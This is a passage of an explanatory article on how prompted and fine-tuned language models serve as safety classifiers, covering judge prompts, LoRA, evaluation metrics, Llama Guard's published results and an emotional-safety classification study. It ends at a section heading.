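# Zero-shot, one-shot and fine-tuned language models as safety judges

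## What a safety judge is, and how zero-shot, one-shot and fine-tuned use differ

A safety judge is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The text may be a request to an AI assistant or the assistant's reply. Like any other language model, a judge takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Whoever runs it has to set it up so that the next token is a verdict. In zero-shot use, they give the model written instructions without examples. In one-shot use, the instructions include one labelled example, and in few-shot use they include several. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled data, which changes the model itself. A guard model is a safety judge that its developers trained for the task before releasing it.

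Companies use judges to filter live traffic. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model built at Meta that checks an assistant's inputs and outputs as separate tasks. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows why the tasks differ, using the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. The request is harmful, but if the assistant declines, the reply is safe. A filter on requests would block this exchange before the assistant replied, while a filter on replies would let the refusal through.

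Researchers also use judges to score safety benchmarks, because a benchmark can produce far more replies than people have time to read. In *BanglaShield* (2026), a benchmark of prompts in Bangla, two prompted language models score every reply independently, and a third model settles their disagreements. Other benchmarks come with a fine-tuned scorer. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists two: MD-Judge, from SALAD-Bench, and the HarmBench classifier, a Llama 2 model that its developers trained on labels from GPT-4. A judge's errors carry over into the published safety score of the model being tested.

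The HarmBench classifier also illustrates a further use, which is labelling training data. Mishra and colleagues had one prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, label nearly 42,000 pairs of prompt and reply, after checking it against two people on 1,050 of them. The developers of *Shieldstral* (2026), a guard model with 3 billion parameters, ran an open-source language model over public safety datasets and threw out the examples where its label and the dataset's label disagreed. So a fine-tuned judge may have learned its idea of harm partly from a prompted one. (This is worth remembering whenever a trained judge beats a prompted judge on labels of the same origin.)

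### The parts of a judge prompt

The judge prompt is the text that instructs the judge, as distinct from the user's request, which is only the material to judge. It usually has four parts: the task, the policy (the written definition of what counts as unsafe), the item to judge and the output format. Llama Guard's prompt has this structure, and Shieldstral's cuts the same content slightly differently, into an instruction, a yes/no question and a document. Here is a short zero-shot judge prompt for an imaginary cooking assistant:

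```
Task: Decide whether the reply below is safe or unsafe.
Policy: A reply is unsafe if following it could injure
someone in the kitchen. Every other reply is safe.
Reply to judge: "Let the pan cool before you wash it."
Output: Answer with one word, safe or unsafe.
```

The one-shot form adds a single labelled example and leaves everything else alone:

```
Task: Decide whether the reply below is safe or unsafe.
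Policy: A reply is unsafe if following it could injure
someone in the kitchen. Every other reply is safe.
Example reply: "Lift the hot pan with a wet cloth."
Label of the example: unsafe
Reply to judge: "Let the pan cool before you wash it."
Output: Answer with one word, safe or unsafe.
```

The example adds information that the policy only implies. A wet cloth conducts heat, so advice to use one can sound careful and still be unsafe. A model that had missed this could learn from the example that the policy covers such advice.

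A prompt that shows only the output format is still zero-shot, even if the sample looks like an example. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-shot judge prompts with the heading "Examples", followed by the two permitted outputs, "Safe" and "Unsafe", in the required punctuation. Neither output is attached to a request, so the model learns how to write its answer but not which requests should get which answer. The prompts also lack a policy. They ask whether a text is safe without defining "safe", which leaves the model to rely on whatever meaning it learned in earlier training. Many judge prompts have the same gap, and a weak zero-shot score can come from the missing policy as easily as from the model.

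### What changes: the text or the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, used to turn incoming text into probabilities. In zero-shot use, the operator sends the judge prompt, and the model uses its fixed weights to compute a probability for each possible next token. One-shot use works the same way, except that the prompt also includes an example. Nothing carries over to the next call, so the operator has to send the example with every item and pay for processing it each time.

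The vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3. The paper defines zero-shot use as giving the model an instruction in natural language with no demonstrations. One-shot use adds one demonstration, and few-shot use adds as many as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. None of these changes the model's weights. In the paper's translation example, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints, the zero-shot prompt is an instruction to translate English to French followed by the word "cheese". The one-shot prompt adds a line that pairs "sea otter" with "loutre de mer".

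Fine-tuning happens before anyone uses the judge. The training program runs a batch of labelled examples through the model, compares the model's probabilities with the correct labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to make those labels more probable. It repeats this for each batch. Brown and colleagues say fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The fine-tuned judge may receive the same prompt as a zero-shot judge, so readers can't tell from the prompt alone which kind of use a researcher measured.

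Brown and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning gives strong results on many benchmarks, but that the model may pick up accidental features of its training data and then do poorly on data from elsewhere. Zero-shot use mostly avoids that risk, but they called it "unfairly hard" in some cases because even a person may not know what format the questioner wants without seeing an example. A safety judge may therefore make a zero-shot error because the model fails to recognise the harm, because the prompt draws the line in a different place from the labels, or because the output is in a form that the scoring program cannot use. In BanglaShield, for example, the program still could not read four of one tested model's outputs after retries, and the researchers scored them as wrong.

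### From the first output token to a score

The plainest way to get a verdict is to let the model write its answer and look for the word "safe" or "unsafe". More information is available, though, because the model computes a probability for both words before it writes either. Shieldstral's developers phrase every task as a yes/no question and use the raw values that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first output token, $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$. The score is

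$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

If $z_{yes}$ is 2 and $z_{no}$ is 1, the score is about 0.73. Shieldstral flags an item when the score reaches a threshold of 0.5. Chegini and colleagues obtain their score in much the same way. They supply the opening of the answer themselves, up to the quotation mark, so that the very next token has to be the verdict. (If the judge writes out its reasoning first, they take the score from the verdict token that follows the reasoning.)

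If the judge gives a score, the operator can adjust the threshold for flagging. A service that cannot tolerate many false alarms might flag only items above 0.9, and a service for children might flag everything above 0.2. A verdict without a score has no threshold to adjust, and some of the metrics below can't be computed from it. For instance, Inan and colleagues had no probabilities for GPT-4, so they had to compare it with Llama Guard on verdicts alone.

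### What training optimises, and what LoRA is

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the model was, called the loss. For a judge that answers in one word, the standard loss on an item is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct word. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The judge prompt affects the loss only as input, so the loss does not include how well the model predicts the words of the policy or the item. When Mishra and colleagues train guard models that generate text, they apply the loss only to the decision tokens.

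There is some choice about what the loss covers. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, distinguish these output formats:

- A classification head is a small new layer on top of the model with two outputs, safe and unsafe. The loss covers only those two classes, and the new layer starts from fresh weights.
- A generated verdict uses the model's existing output layer. Training has to move probability onto the verdict word from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, many of which would have been reasonable ways to begin an answer.
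- A verdict followed by a one-sentence reason extends the loss to the words of the reason. Since the verdict comes first, the reason cannot influence it when the judge is in use, and any benefit has to come through training.

A model fine-tuned to generate a verdict learns the required format along with the policy. Some of its gain over a zero-shot baseline may therefore come from formatting its answers correctly, which stricter output constraints might have achieved without fine-tuning.

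Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and for a large model that takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Next to a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA places two thin ones: $B$, with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor, the model then computes with

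$$W = W_0 + BA$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training with exactly its old behaviour. The saving comes from keeping $r$ small. A square matrix with 1,024 rows has 1,048,576 weights, and with $r = 16$ the two thin matrices have 32,768 between them, or about 3%. Alderete and colleagues use that value of $r$ on models with 400 million parameters, and they end up training an add-on of 8.1 million, about 2% of the total.

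Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the operator can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, and the judge then runs as fast as the original model. A judge with a LoRA add-on counts as fine-tuned because the weights that produce its verdicts have changed.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Brown and colleagues use "zero-shot" to describe a prompt that has instructions but no labelled examples. Many papers on safety judges instead use the word for a trained classifier that researchers test without training it further on the data at hand. Mishra and colleagues run five released classifiers in a "zero-shot setting" before fine-tuning them. One of the five detects prompt injection (text that tries to override an assistant's instructions) and takes no written instructions. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety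 classifier, reports a "zero-shot" result for a part of the classifier that its developers had trained to detect hate speech.

A guard model used "zero-shot" may still have been trained on a lot of data similar to the benchmark. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) runs four guard models "in zero-shot mode" on eight benchmarks, and includes one of the models because it comes from the same source as one of the benchmarks.

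A low score means different things in the two cases. When a general-purpose model does badly with instructions alone, either the instructions or the model's grasp of them was inadequate. When a released guard model does badly, a likely reason is that its developers trained it on a different policy, and it is applying that policy well. Neither result reveals how much the same model could improve with training. (Brown and colleagues were already complaining in 2020 that "zero-shot" was ambiguous, for yet another reason: people applied it to any use without a weight update, even when the prompt had demonstrations in it.)

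### Measuring a judge

Suppose a judge classifies 10,000 replies, of which 400 are harmful. It flags 300 of the harmful replies and misses 100. It also flags 300 of the 9,600 safe replies and lets the other 9,300 through. The table compares this judge with a useless one that always answers "safe".

| Metric | Definition and calculation | This judge | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged replies that are harmful: 300 / 600 | 50% | undefined |
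| Recall | share of harmful replies that the judge flags: 300 / 400 | 75% | 0% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 60% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | share of safe replies that the judge flags: 300 / 9,600 | 3.1% | 0% |
| Accuracy | share of all replies with the right label: 9,600 / 10,000 | 96% | 96% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of recall and the share of safe replies that pass: (75% + 96.9%) / 2 | 85.9% | 50% |

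Accuracy does not distinguish the two judges because 96% of the replies are safe. Balanced accuracy gives the harmful and the safe replies equal weight, so the useless judge scores only 50%. F1 ignores the 9,300 safe replies that passed and is high only when precision and recall are both reasonably high. Papers often call the false-alarm rate the "false-positive rate" and recall the "true-positive rate".

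The 4% share of harmful replies in this example is realistic enough (3.66% of the pairs in Mishra and colleagues' corpus are harmful), and it strongly affects precision. If half of the 10,000 replies were harmful and the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would catch 3,750 harmful replies and raise about 156 false alarms, so precision would rise from 50% to 96%. Benchmarks tend to have a much larger share of harmful items than real traffic does, so their precision figures make a judge look better than it would be in use. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a precision of 91.8%, a recall of 90.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3% on benchmarks for a small guard model that checks requests. If that recall and false-alarm rate held on traffic with 4% harmful requests, precision would be about 47%.

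Figures from real traffic are lower still for some guard models. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper on a Polish guard model of the same name, ran several judges on 3,000 random user prompts and had people check what each one flagged, under that judge's own policy. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 13.6%, and Bielik Guard had 77.7%. Nobody checked the prompts that passed, so recall is unknown, and a judge can get high precision by flagging very little. Filters for live traffic therefore need both a limit on false alarms and a target for recall. Chegini and colleagues think the limit often has to be below 1%, and they report recall at thresholds strict enough to meet it.

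The metrics so far depend on the threshold. Two others measure how well the scores rank harmful items above safe ones, whatever the threshold. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of harmful items, which is 0.04 in the example. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so a random ranking scores 0.5. Changing the threshold can fix a judge that ranks well but flags too much, but it can't fix poor ranking.

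ROC-AUC and AUPRC can differ widely for the same judge. Suppose a judge ranks 100 replies from most to least likely to be harmful, and the only two harmful ones come fifth and tenth. Each harmful reply outranks nearly all the safe ones, so ROC-AUC is 0.94. But precision is only 20% at both the fifth and tenth positions, so AUPRC is about 0.2. Chegini and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that ROC analysis can look too optimistic when most items are safe.

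Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, people or models, after correcting for chance. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement that two labellers would reach by labelling at random, each at their own usual rate, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the 10,000-reply example, the judge has a kappa of 0.58 with the true labels, while the judge that always answers "safe" has a kappa of 0, even though it matches 96% of them. In BanglaShield, the two model judges agree on 81.9% of replies, but their kappa is 0.56.

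People do not agree perfectly either. Mishra and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 92.6% of the 1,050 pairs, but one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. Chance alone would produce about 78% agreement at those rates, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.66. The counts imply that both annotators marked the same 93 pairs as harmful. Scoring the second annotator as a judge against the first annotator's labels would give a precision of 90% and a recall of only 58%.

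## Llama Guard: one model prompted, given examples and trained further

In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard with a paper that compared most of these uses. Inan and colleagues gave the judge a new policy in its prompt, added labelled examples to that prompt, and separately trained the judge further on outside data. They also tested the untuned language model it was built on, which provides a baseline, though a poor one.

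### Training a judge to read its policy

Llama Guard is fine-tuned from Llama2-7b, the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, which Meta's researchers chose mainly because it is cheap to run. For training data, they took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and replaced the original replies with new ones from an internal Llama model, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team (people who probe models for weaknesses) then labelled every message and reply under a policy with six categories of harm, which produced 13,997 labelled pairs. The researchers used a random three quarters of the pairs for training, which took 500 steps, or about one pass through the data. They kept the rest as the test set.

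A model trained this way could memorise the six categories and ignore the policy in its prompt. To prevent that, Inan and colleagues varied the policy at random during training. Take a message that asks how to break into a neighbour's shed, which violates the category on criminal planning. In some training examples the program deletes a few of the other categories, and the correct answer is still "unsafe". In others it deletes criminal planning itself and changes the correct answer to "safe". The model therefore sees similar messages with opposite labels, and it can only get both right by using the policy. The program also shuffles the category numbers, so that the model can't learn that category 3, say, always means criminal planning. (Some later guard models take this idea much further and train on all sorts of written policies.)

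### New categories and examples in the prompt

To see whether Llama Guard could follow someone else's policy, Inan and colleagues used a test set that OpenAI had published with its moderation tool. It has 1,680 prompts labeled for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. They changed only the judge prompt, not Llama Guard's weights.

| Judge and prompt | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own policy | 0.837 |
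| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.856 |

Switching to OpenAI's categories added only 0.010, which is surprisingly little for a model trained to read its policy. The model may have mostly ignored the new policy, or the new policy may seldom have changed the correct answer. The two policies overlap heavily on hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and Llama Guard's extra categories, such as weapons and drugs, matter only if the test set has many messages about them that OpenAI labels as safe.

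The last change to the prompt added 0.025 to Llama Guard's score and took it past OpenAI's tool on OpenAI's own data. Inan and colleagues conclude that prompting is an effective and cheap way to adapt a judge. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, though their conclusion may well be right. Their table lists only categories for the 0.847 prompt, and both descriptions and examples for the 0.872 prompt, but elsewhere they say their standard zero-shot prompt includes brief descriptions. If the 0.847 prompt had no descriptions, the last change added both descriptions and examples, and the one-line descriptions could account for some of the gain.

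The paper also gives no confidence intervals. Treating AUPRC roughly as a proportion of the harmful items gives each score a 95% margin of about 0.017 either way if all 1,680 test items were harmful, and a wider margin if fewer were. The differences between prompts are more reliable than the separate scores because every prompt was tested on the same items, but the step of 0.010 could easily be noise.

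OpenAI's test set has eight categories, so two to four examples for each would make 16 to 32 in total. Inan and colleagues report a single score for them, so we also don't know whether a different selection would have done better or worse. They did not test one-shot use, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain one example would have brought.

### Further training on outside data

ToxicChat is a dataset of about 10,000 messages that real users sent to the online demo of the Vicuna chatbot, with labels for toxicity. With ToxicChat's policy in the prompt and no examples, Llama Guard scored 0.626. Inan and colleagues then fine-tuned both Llama Guard and Llama2-7b on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data. Llama Guard was better when both models had the same amount of data, and with 20% of the data it was about as good as Llama2-7b was with all of it.

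The training half of the January 2024 version of ToxicChat has 5,082 examples, so 20% is about 1,000. A team that downloads Llama Guard and has to pay for new labels would save a lot. The result is weaker evidence of how efficiently models learn, because Llama Guard had already trained on more than 10,000 of Meta's pairs. It had also learned the task itself from those pairs, including how to answer with "safe" or "unsafe", whereas Llama2-7b had to learn both the task and the policy from ToxicChat.

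Meta ran a similar experiment on Llama Guard 2, the 2024 successor. According to the model card (the technical description published with a model), further training on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers, raised F1 on that dataset from 0.736 to 0.852, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. BeaverTails has a lower threshold for calling something unsafe than Meta's policy does, so the model probably learned to flag more. Mishra and colleagues later retrained Llama Guard 3 similarly, on their labels for replies.

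### A baseline of zero

Inan and colleagues also tried to get a zero-shot score for Llama2-7b on ToxicChat. The model produced only malformed outputs instead of "safe" or "unsafe", so they set its AUPRC to zero.

The zero stands for a missing result, because no ranking of ToxicChat's messages could score that low. About 7% of the messages are toxic, judging from error rates that other researchers have published for the dataset, so a random ranking would score about 0.07, and even one with every toxic message at the bottom would score about 0.04. Anyone who reads the zero as a measurement will overestimate how much Meta's training improved the model's judgment, because some of the rise from 0 to 0.626 came from teaching the model to answer in the right form.

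Inan and colleagues could have computed a meaningful score from the first-token probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", which exist even if the model would have written neither word. The resulting ranking might have been bad, but it would have measured the model's judgement. A few-shot prompt, which shows the model the format, would also have been worth trying.

Format errors and judgement errors don't always occur together. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) asked three Llama 3 chat models whether conversations from BeaverTails described harmful behaviour, and told them to answer "yes" or "no" and explain. Their program looked for a yes or a no and counted any response with neither as unsafe.

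| Untuned model | Unreadable answers | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 45% | 72% | 78% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0% | 99% | 99% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19% | 77% | 71% | 0.67 |

The 3-billion-parameter model always followed the format, but it was useless as a judge because it flagged almost everything. Its F1 of 0.72 is the best of the three, yet always answering "unsafe" would score about 0.73 on this data. For the other two models, the false-alarm rate includes safe conversations that they may have judged correctly but in a form the program couldn't read. When Elesedy and colleagues counted unreadable answers as safe instead, the results didn't improve dramatically.

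They then froze the same three models and trained only a small new output layer on BeaverTails, with at most about 57,000 weights. F1 rose to between 0.83 and 0.85. Training LoRA add-ons as well raised it to between 0.86 and 0.88. Most of the gain therefore came without changing how the models process text. This suggests that they already had much of the information needed to separate harmful conversations from safe ones, and that the prompt had not brought it out. Format was only part of the problem, though, because the prompt also contained no policy, while the new layer learned from examples which conversations BeaverTails labels harmful.

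The same problem affects comparisons between plain Llama models and Llama Guard models. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) tests five of each on a list of common security risks. It attributes part of the gap between them to the guard models' training for exactly this classification task, which plain models have to approximate by generating text.

### 0.945 on Meta's data and 0.626 on ToxicChat

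Llama Guard scored 0.945 on user messages from Meta's own test set but 0.626 on ToxicChat. Meta's test set came from the same source as the training data and was labelled by the same team under the same policy, while ToxicChat has a different policy and a different kind of user. OpenAI's tool also did better on its own company's data, scoring 0.856 there and 0.764 on Meta's. On ToxicChat, which none of the tools had trained on, Llama Guard still scored highest, ahead of OpenAI's tool at 0.588 and Perspective API, an older filter for online comments, at 0.532.

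Some of the drop in AUPRC from 0.945 to 0.626 comes from the different shares of harmful messages, about 48% in Meta's dataset and 7% in ToxicChat. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision of 88% and a recall of 86% on Meta's messages, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 11%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same on data with 7% harmful messages, precision would fall to about 37%. AUPRC would fall too, even though the judge would be just as good at telling harmful from safe. The drop therefore overstates how much Llama Guard lost by moving to a new policy. ROC-AUC would have been a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of harmful items, but Inan and colleagues don't report it.

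### Later versions and the GPT-4 baseline

Llama Guard 2, released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters and covers 11 categories of harm, which Meta took from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Llama Guard 3, from the same year, covers 14 categories and eight languages. Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, has 12 billion parameters and can judge images. Meta's developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, describes it as the latest Llama Guard model.

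Meta compared the first three versions with GPT-4, which it used as a zero-shot judge. The table shows F1 on Meta's in-house test sets. The figures for the third and fourth versions come from their model cards, *Llama Guard 3 8B* and *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

| Test set made for | New guard model | Previous version | GPT-4, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (replies) | 0.884 | none | 0.801 |
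| Llama Guard 2 | 0.915 | 0.665 | 0.796 |
| Llama Guard 3 (English replies) | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.805 |
| Llama Guard 4 (English replies) | 0.61 | 0.53 | not reported |

GPT-4 scores about 0.80 on all three test sets where Meta tried it, while the guard models' scores look much less stable. Llama Guard fell from 0.884 on its own test set to 0.665 on the next one, which Meta attributes to the increase from 6 categories to 11, since the model wasn't trained on the new ones. Llama Guard 2 fell less, from 0.915 to 0.877. (The last row isn't comparable with the others because Meta gave every category equal weight in the average, and rare categories tend to lower such an average.) A guard model's score on its developer's test set is therefore a good guide for someone who wants that developer's policy, but it probably overstates how well the model would work for anyone else.

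GPT-4's weakness in these tests was false alarms. It flagged about 15% of the safe items in Meta's tests of Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, while the new guard model flagged 4% each time. The gap was far larger on some specialised tasks, such as detecting attempts to abuse a code interpreter (a tool that lets an assistant run programs), where GPT-4 flagged 90% of the safe items and Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.5%. Meta didn't have probabilities from GPT-4, so it couldn't check how much recall GPT-4 would lose at a false-alarm rate of 4%. Meta also chose GPT-4's judge prompt, and a company has less reason to refine the prompt for a competitor's model than to train its own.

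Results are more mixed on public test sets. Meta ran Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 on three that use different policies from its own.

| Test set | Llama Guard 2: F1 | False-alarm rate | GPT-4: F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.884 | 8.4% | 0.895 | 12.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.807 | 6.0% | 0.842 | 9.2% |
| BeaverTails | 0.736 | 5.9% | 0.802 | 25.6% |

GPT-4 has the higher F1 and the higher false-alarm rate on all three. Meta argues that false alarms at this level could make GPT-4 impractical as a filter, which is reasonable for live traffic. For scoring a benchmark, where a false alarm doesn't block anyone's request, GPT-4 might have been the better choice. The version of Llama Guard 2 that Meta fine-tuned further on BeaverTails beat GPT-4 on that dataset in both F1 and false-alarm rate.

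With Llama Guard 4, Meta stopped publishing comparisons with competitors' models because, it said, those models typically follow different policies. This is a fair objection to comparing guard models with each other, but a weaker one to comparing them with a general-purpose model, which can receive Meta's policy in its prompt, as GPT-4 did in the tests of Llama Guard 3.

### Scores from outside Meta

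Other developers have tested all four versions of Llama Guard on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, usually to show that their own guard model is better. The F1 scores below for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4 come from *WildGuard* (2024). The scores for Llama Guard 3 and 4 come from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and the GPT-4o score comes from *GuardReasoner* (2025), where the model wrote out its reasoning before the verdict.

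| Judge | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 61.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 | 76.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 53.8 | 79.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.3 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 73.4 | 76.8 |

The later versions show no clear progress on either set, and the original has the best ToxicChat score of the four. One possible reason is that Meta moved its policy towards the MLCommons taxonomy, which mostly covers crimes and other serious hazards, while ToxicChat's labels are about toxicity. Both prompted models beat every Llama Guard on ToxicChat, but GPT-4 comes last on OpenAI's set. In the Qwen3Guard figures, Llama Guard 4 is behind Llama Guard 3 on all seven English prompt benchmarks, by 4 points on average. Meta claims that Llama Guard 4 matches or exceeds Llama Guard 3 on English text, but its comparison used replies and its own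 policy, so both results can be correct.

Small differences in a table like this deserve little weight, because researchers can get very different scores from the same model. Elesedy and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat and found a precision of 52% and a recall of 21%, an F1 of about 0.30, while the Qwen3Guard report gives 0.54. They had given the model whole exchanges. Llama Guard 3 judges the last turn, which in many exchanges was a refusal of an unsafe request. Testing the requests alone brought only a mild increase, so some of the discrepancy remains unexplained.

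Differences in test data can also exaggerate an improvement. Elesedy and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.94 for Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation set, but this isn't comparable with the original Llama Guard's 0.847 because they removed items with incomplete labels. Their precision, recall and false-alarm figures imply that about 61% of the remaining items were harmful, so a random ranking would score about 0.61.

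The scores also depend on the labels. When GuardReasoner's developers corrected the labels they considered wrong, their 8-billion-parameter model gained 11 points of F1 on both sets, from 78.8 to 90.0 on ToxicChat and from 72.0 to 83.4 on OpenAI's. Developers who correct a test set may lean towards their own model's answers, so the labels' true error rate could be lower than these gains suggest. Still, 11 points is more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the OpenAI column above.

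*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, June 2026) is a more independent comparison, because no author sells a guard model. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including Llama Guard 4 and current general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The general-purpose models all received the same zero-shot judge prompt, and each guard model received input in its native format. On ordinary harmful content, the best systems of both kinds had a recall of 93% to 96%, with no significant difference between the two groups, and their false-alarm rates were similarly low. The specialised systems were about five times faster. On jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past safeguards), the general-purpose models had a higher median recall on three of four datasets and a lower median false-alarm rate.

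For the test of ordinary content, Waibl and colleagues kept only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly benign. This makes the labels more trustworthy than ToxicChat's but leaves out the borderline requests on which two policies are most likely to disagree.

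## Llama models of several sizes on emotional-safety labels: what a few examples add

Inan and colleagues raised Llama Guard's score by adding examples to the prompt, but Llama Guard was already trained as a judge, and they may have added category descriptions at the same time. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) tested four general-purpose Llama models that had not been trained as judges. They prompted the models, which had 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with and without labelled examples. They also trained the smallest model with LoRA and used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, as a trained baseline.

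### Image prompts written by GPT-3.5

The data came from 15,869 posts about stress, depression and similar troubles in five public datasets. GPT-3.5 turned each post into three short descriptions of a picture, for a mental health app that generates images. The safe description is hopeful. The borderline one shows distress but no explicit harm, such as someone curled up alone in a dark room. The unsafe one shows a concrete scene from one of Llama Guard's six categories of harm. GPT-3.5 chose suicide and self-harm 8,331 times, drugs 3,970 times, and violence and hate 2,440 times. The other three categories (weapons, sexual content and criminal planning) together have only 200 descriptions.

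So the labels record what GPT-3.5 was meant to write, and Pinzuti and colleagues don't report that people checked them. They warn that the generated text may have quirks of style that a model could exploit. Any such quirks would favour the fine-tuned judges, which were trained on thousands of these descriptions, over the prompted ones, which were given a handful of examples or none.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of size, because the four models come from three releases (Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3) and the largest was trained with newer methods than the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran all four in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits, because they wanted to know what would fit on a phone or laptop.

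### Safe, borderline or unsafe

In one task, the judge had to label a description as safe, borderline or unsafe. The three classes were equally common, so guessing would score 33%. The few-shot prompt had three examples of each class.

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| 3 billion | 50.9% | 78.0% |
| 8 billion | 48.7% | 80.6% |
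| 70 billion | 66.1% | 87.4% |

The gains were between 21 and 32 points. The smallest model with nine examples easily beat the largest model with none. Below 70 billion parameters, size made almost no difference, with or without examples.

The examples probably helped because the name "borderline" doesn't make clear that sadness belongs in that class while a rooftop edge counts as unsafe. According to Pinzuti and colleagues, their zero-shot prompts gave the model only the class names. A judge that never answered "borderline" could score at most 66.7%, and no zero-shot score is above that. This explanation is a guess, since the paper doesn't break down the scores by class. GPT-3.5 had received a full definition of each class when it wrote the data. Putting those definitions in the judge prompt might have produced much of the same gain without any examples, but the study didn't test this.

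### Naming the kind of harm

In the other task, the model first labeled a description as safe or unsafe, then named one of the six categories if it was unsafe. The researchers first ran this task once, with 30 descriptions per category. Giving the models a few examples raised average accuracy over the six categories at every size, from 0% to 21% for the smallest model, 29% to 49% for the next, 43% to 67% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 58% to 74% for the largest.

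They then repeated the test five times on the three common categories, with 100 descriptions of each. The table gives the average accuracy over the five runs, along with the trained models' scores.

| Judge | Drugs | Suicide and self-harm | Violence and hate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, zero-shot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 billion, few-shot | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 1 billion, LoRA | 78% | 81% | 99% | 86% |
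| 3 billion, zero-shot | 3.7% | 100% | 40.3% | 48.0% |
| 3 billion, few-shot | 11.5% | 92.4% | 90.3% | 64.7% |
| 8 billion, zero-shot | 11.3% | 99.8% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| 8 billion, few-shot | 68.9% | 94.6% | 63.5% | 75.7% |
| 70 billion, zero-shot | 23.9% | 100% | 73.6% | 65.9% |
| 70 billion, few-shot | 70.5% | 95.5% | 85.7% | 83.9% |
| DistilBERT, trained | 77% | 79.3% | 95.5% | 83.9% |

There is something odd about how the researchers computed these figures. An average over five runs of 100 descriptions has to be a multiple of 0.2%, and several of the numbers, such as 90.3%, are not. The scoring must have left out some descriptions, perhaps the ones that a model called safe or answered in an unreadable form. If so, the table shows how well each judge names the harm in descriptions it has flagged, and not how many harmful descriptions it catches. (The paper's text also disagrees with its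 tables in a few places. The figures here are from the tables, except DistilBERT's, which appear only in the text.)

### What the examples did

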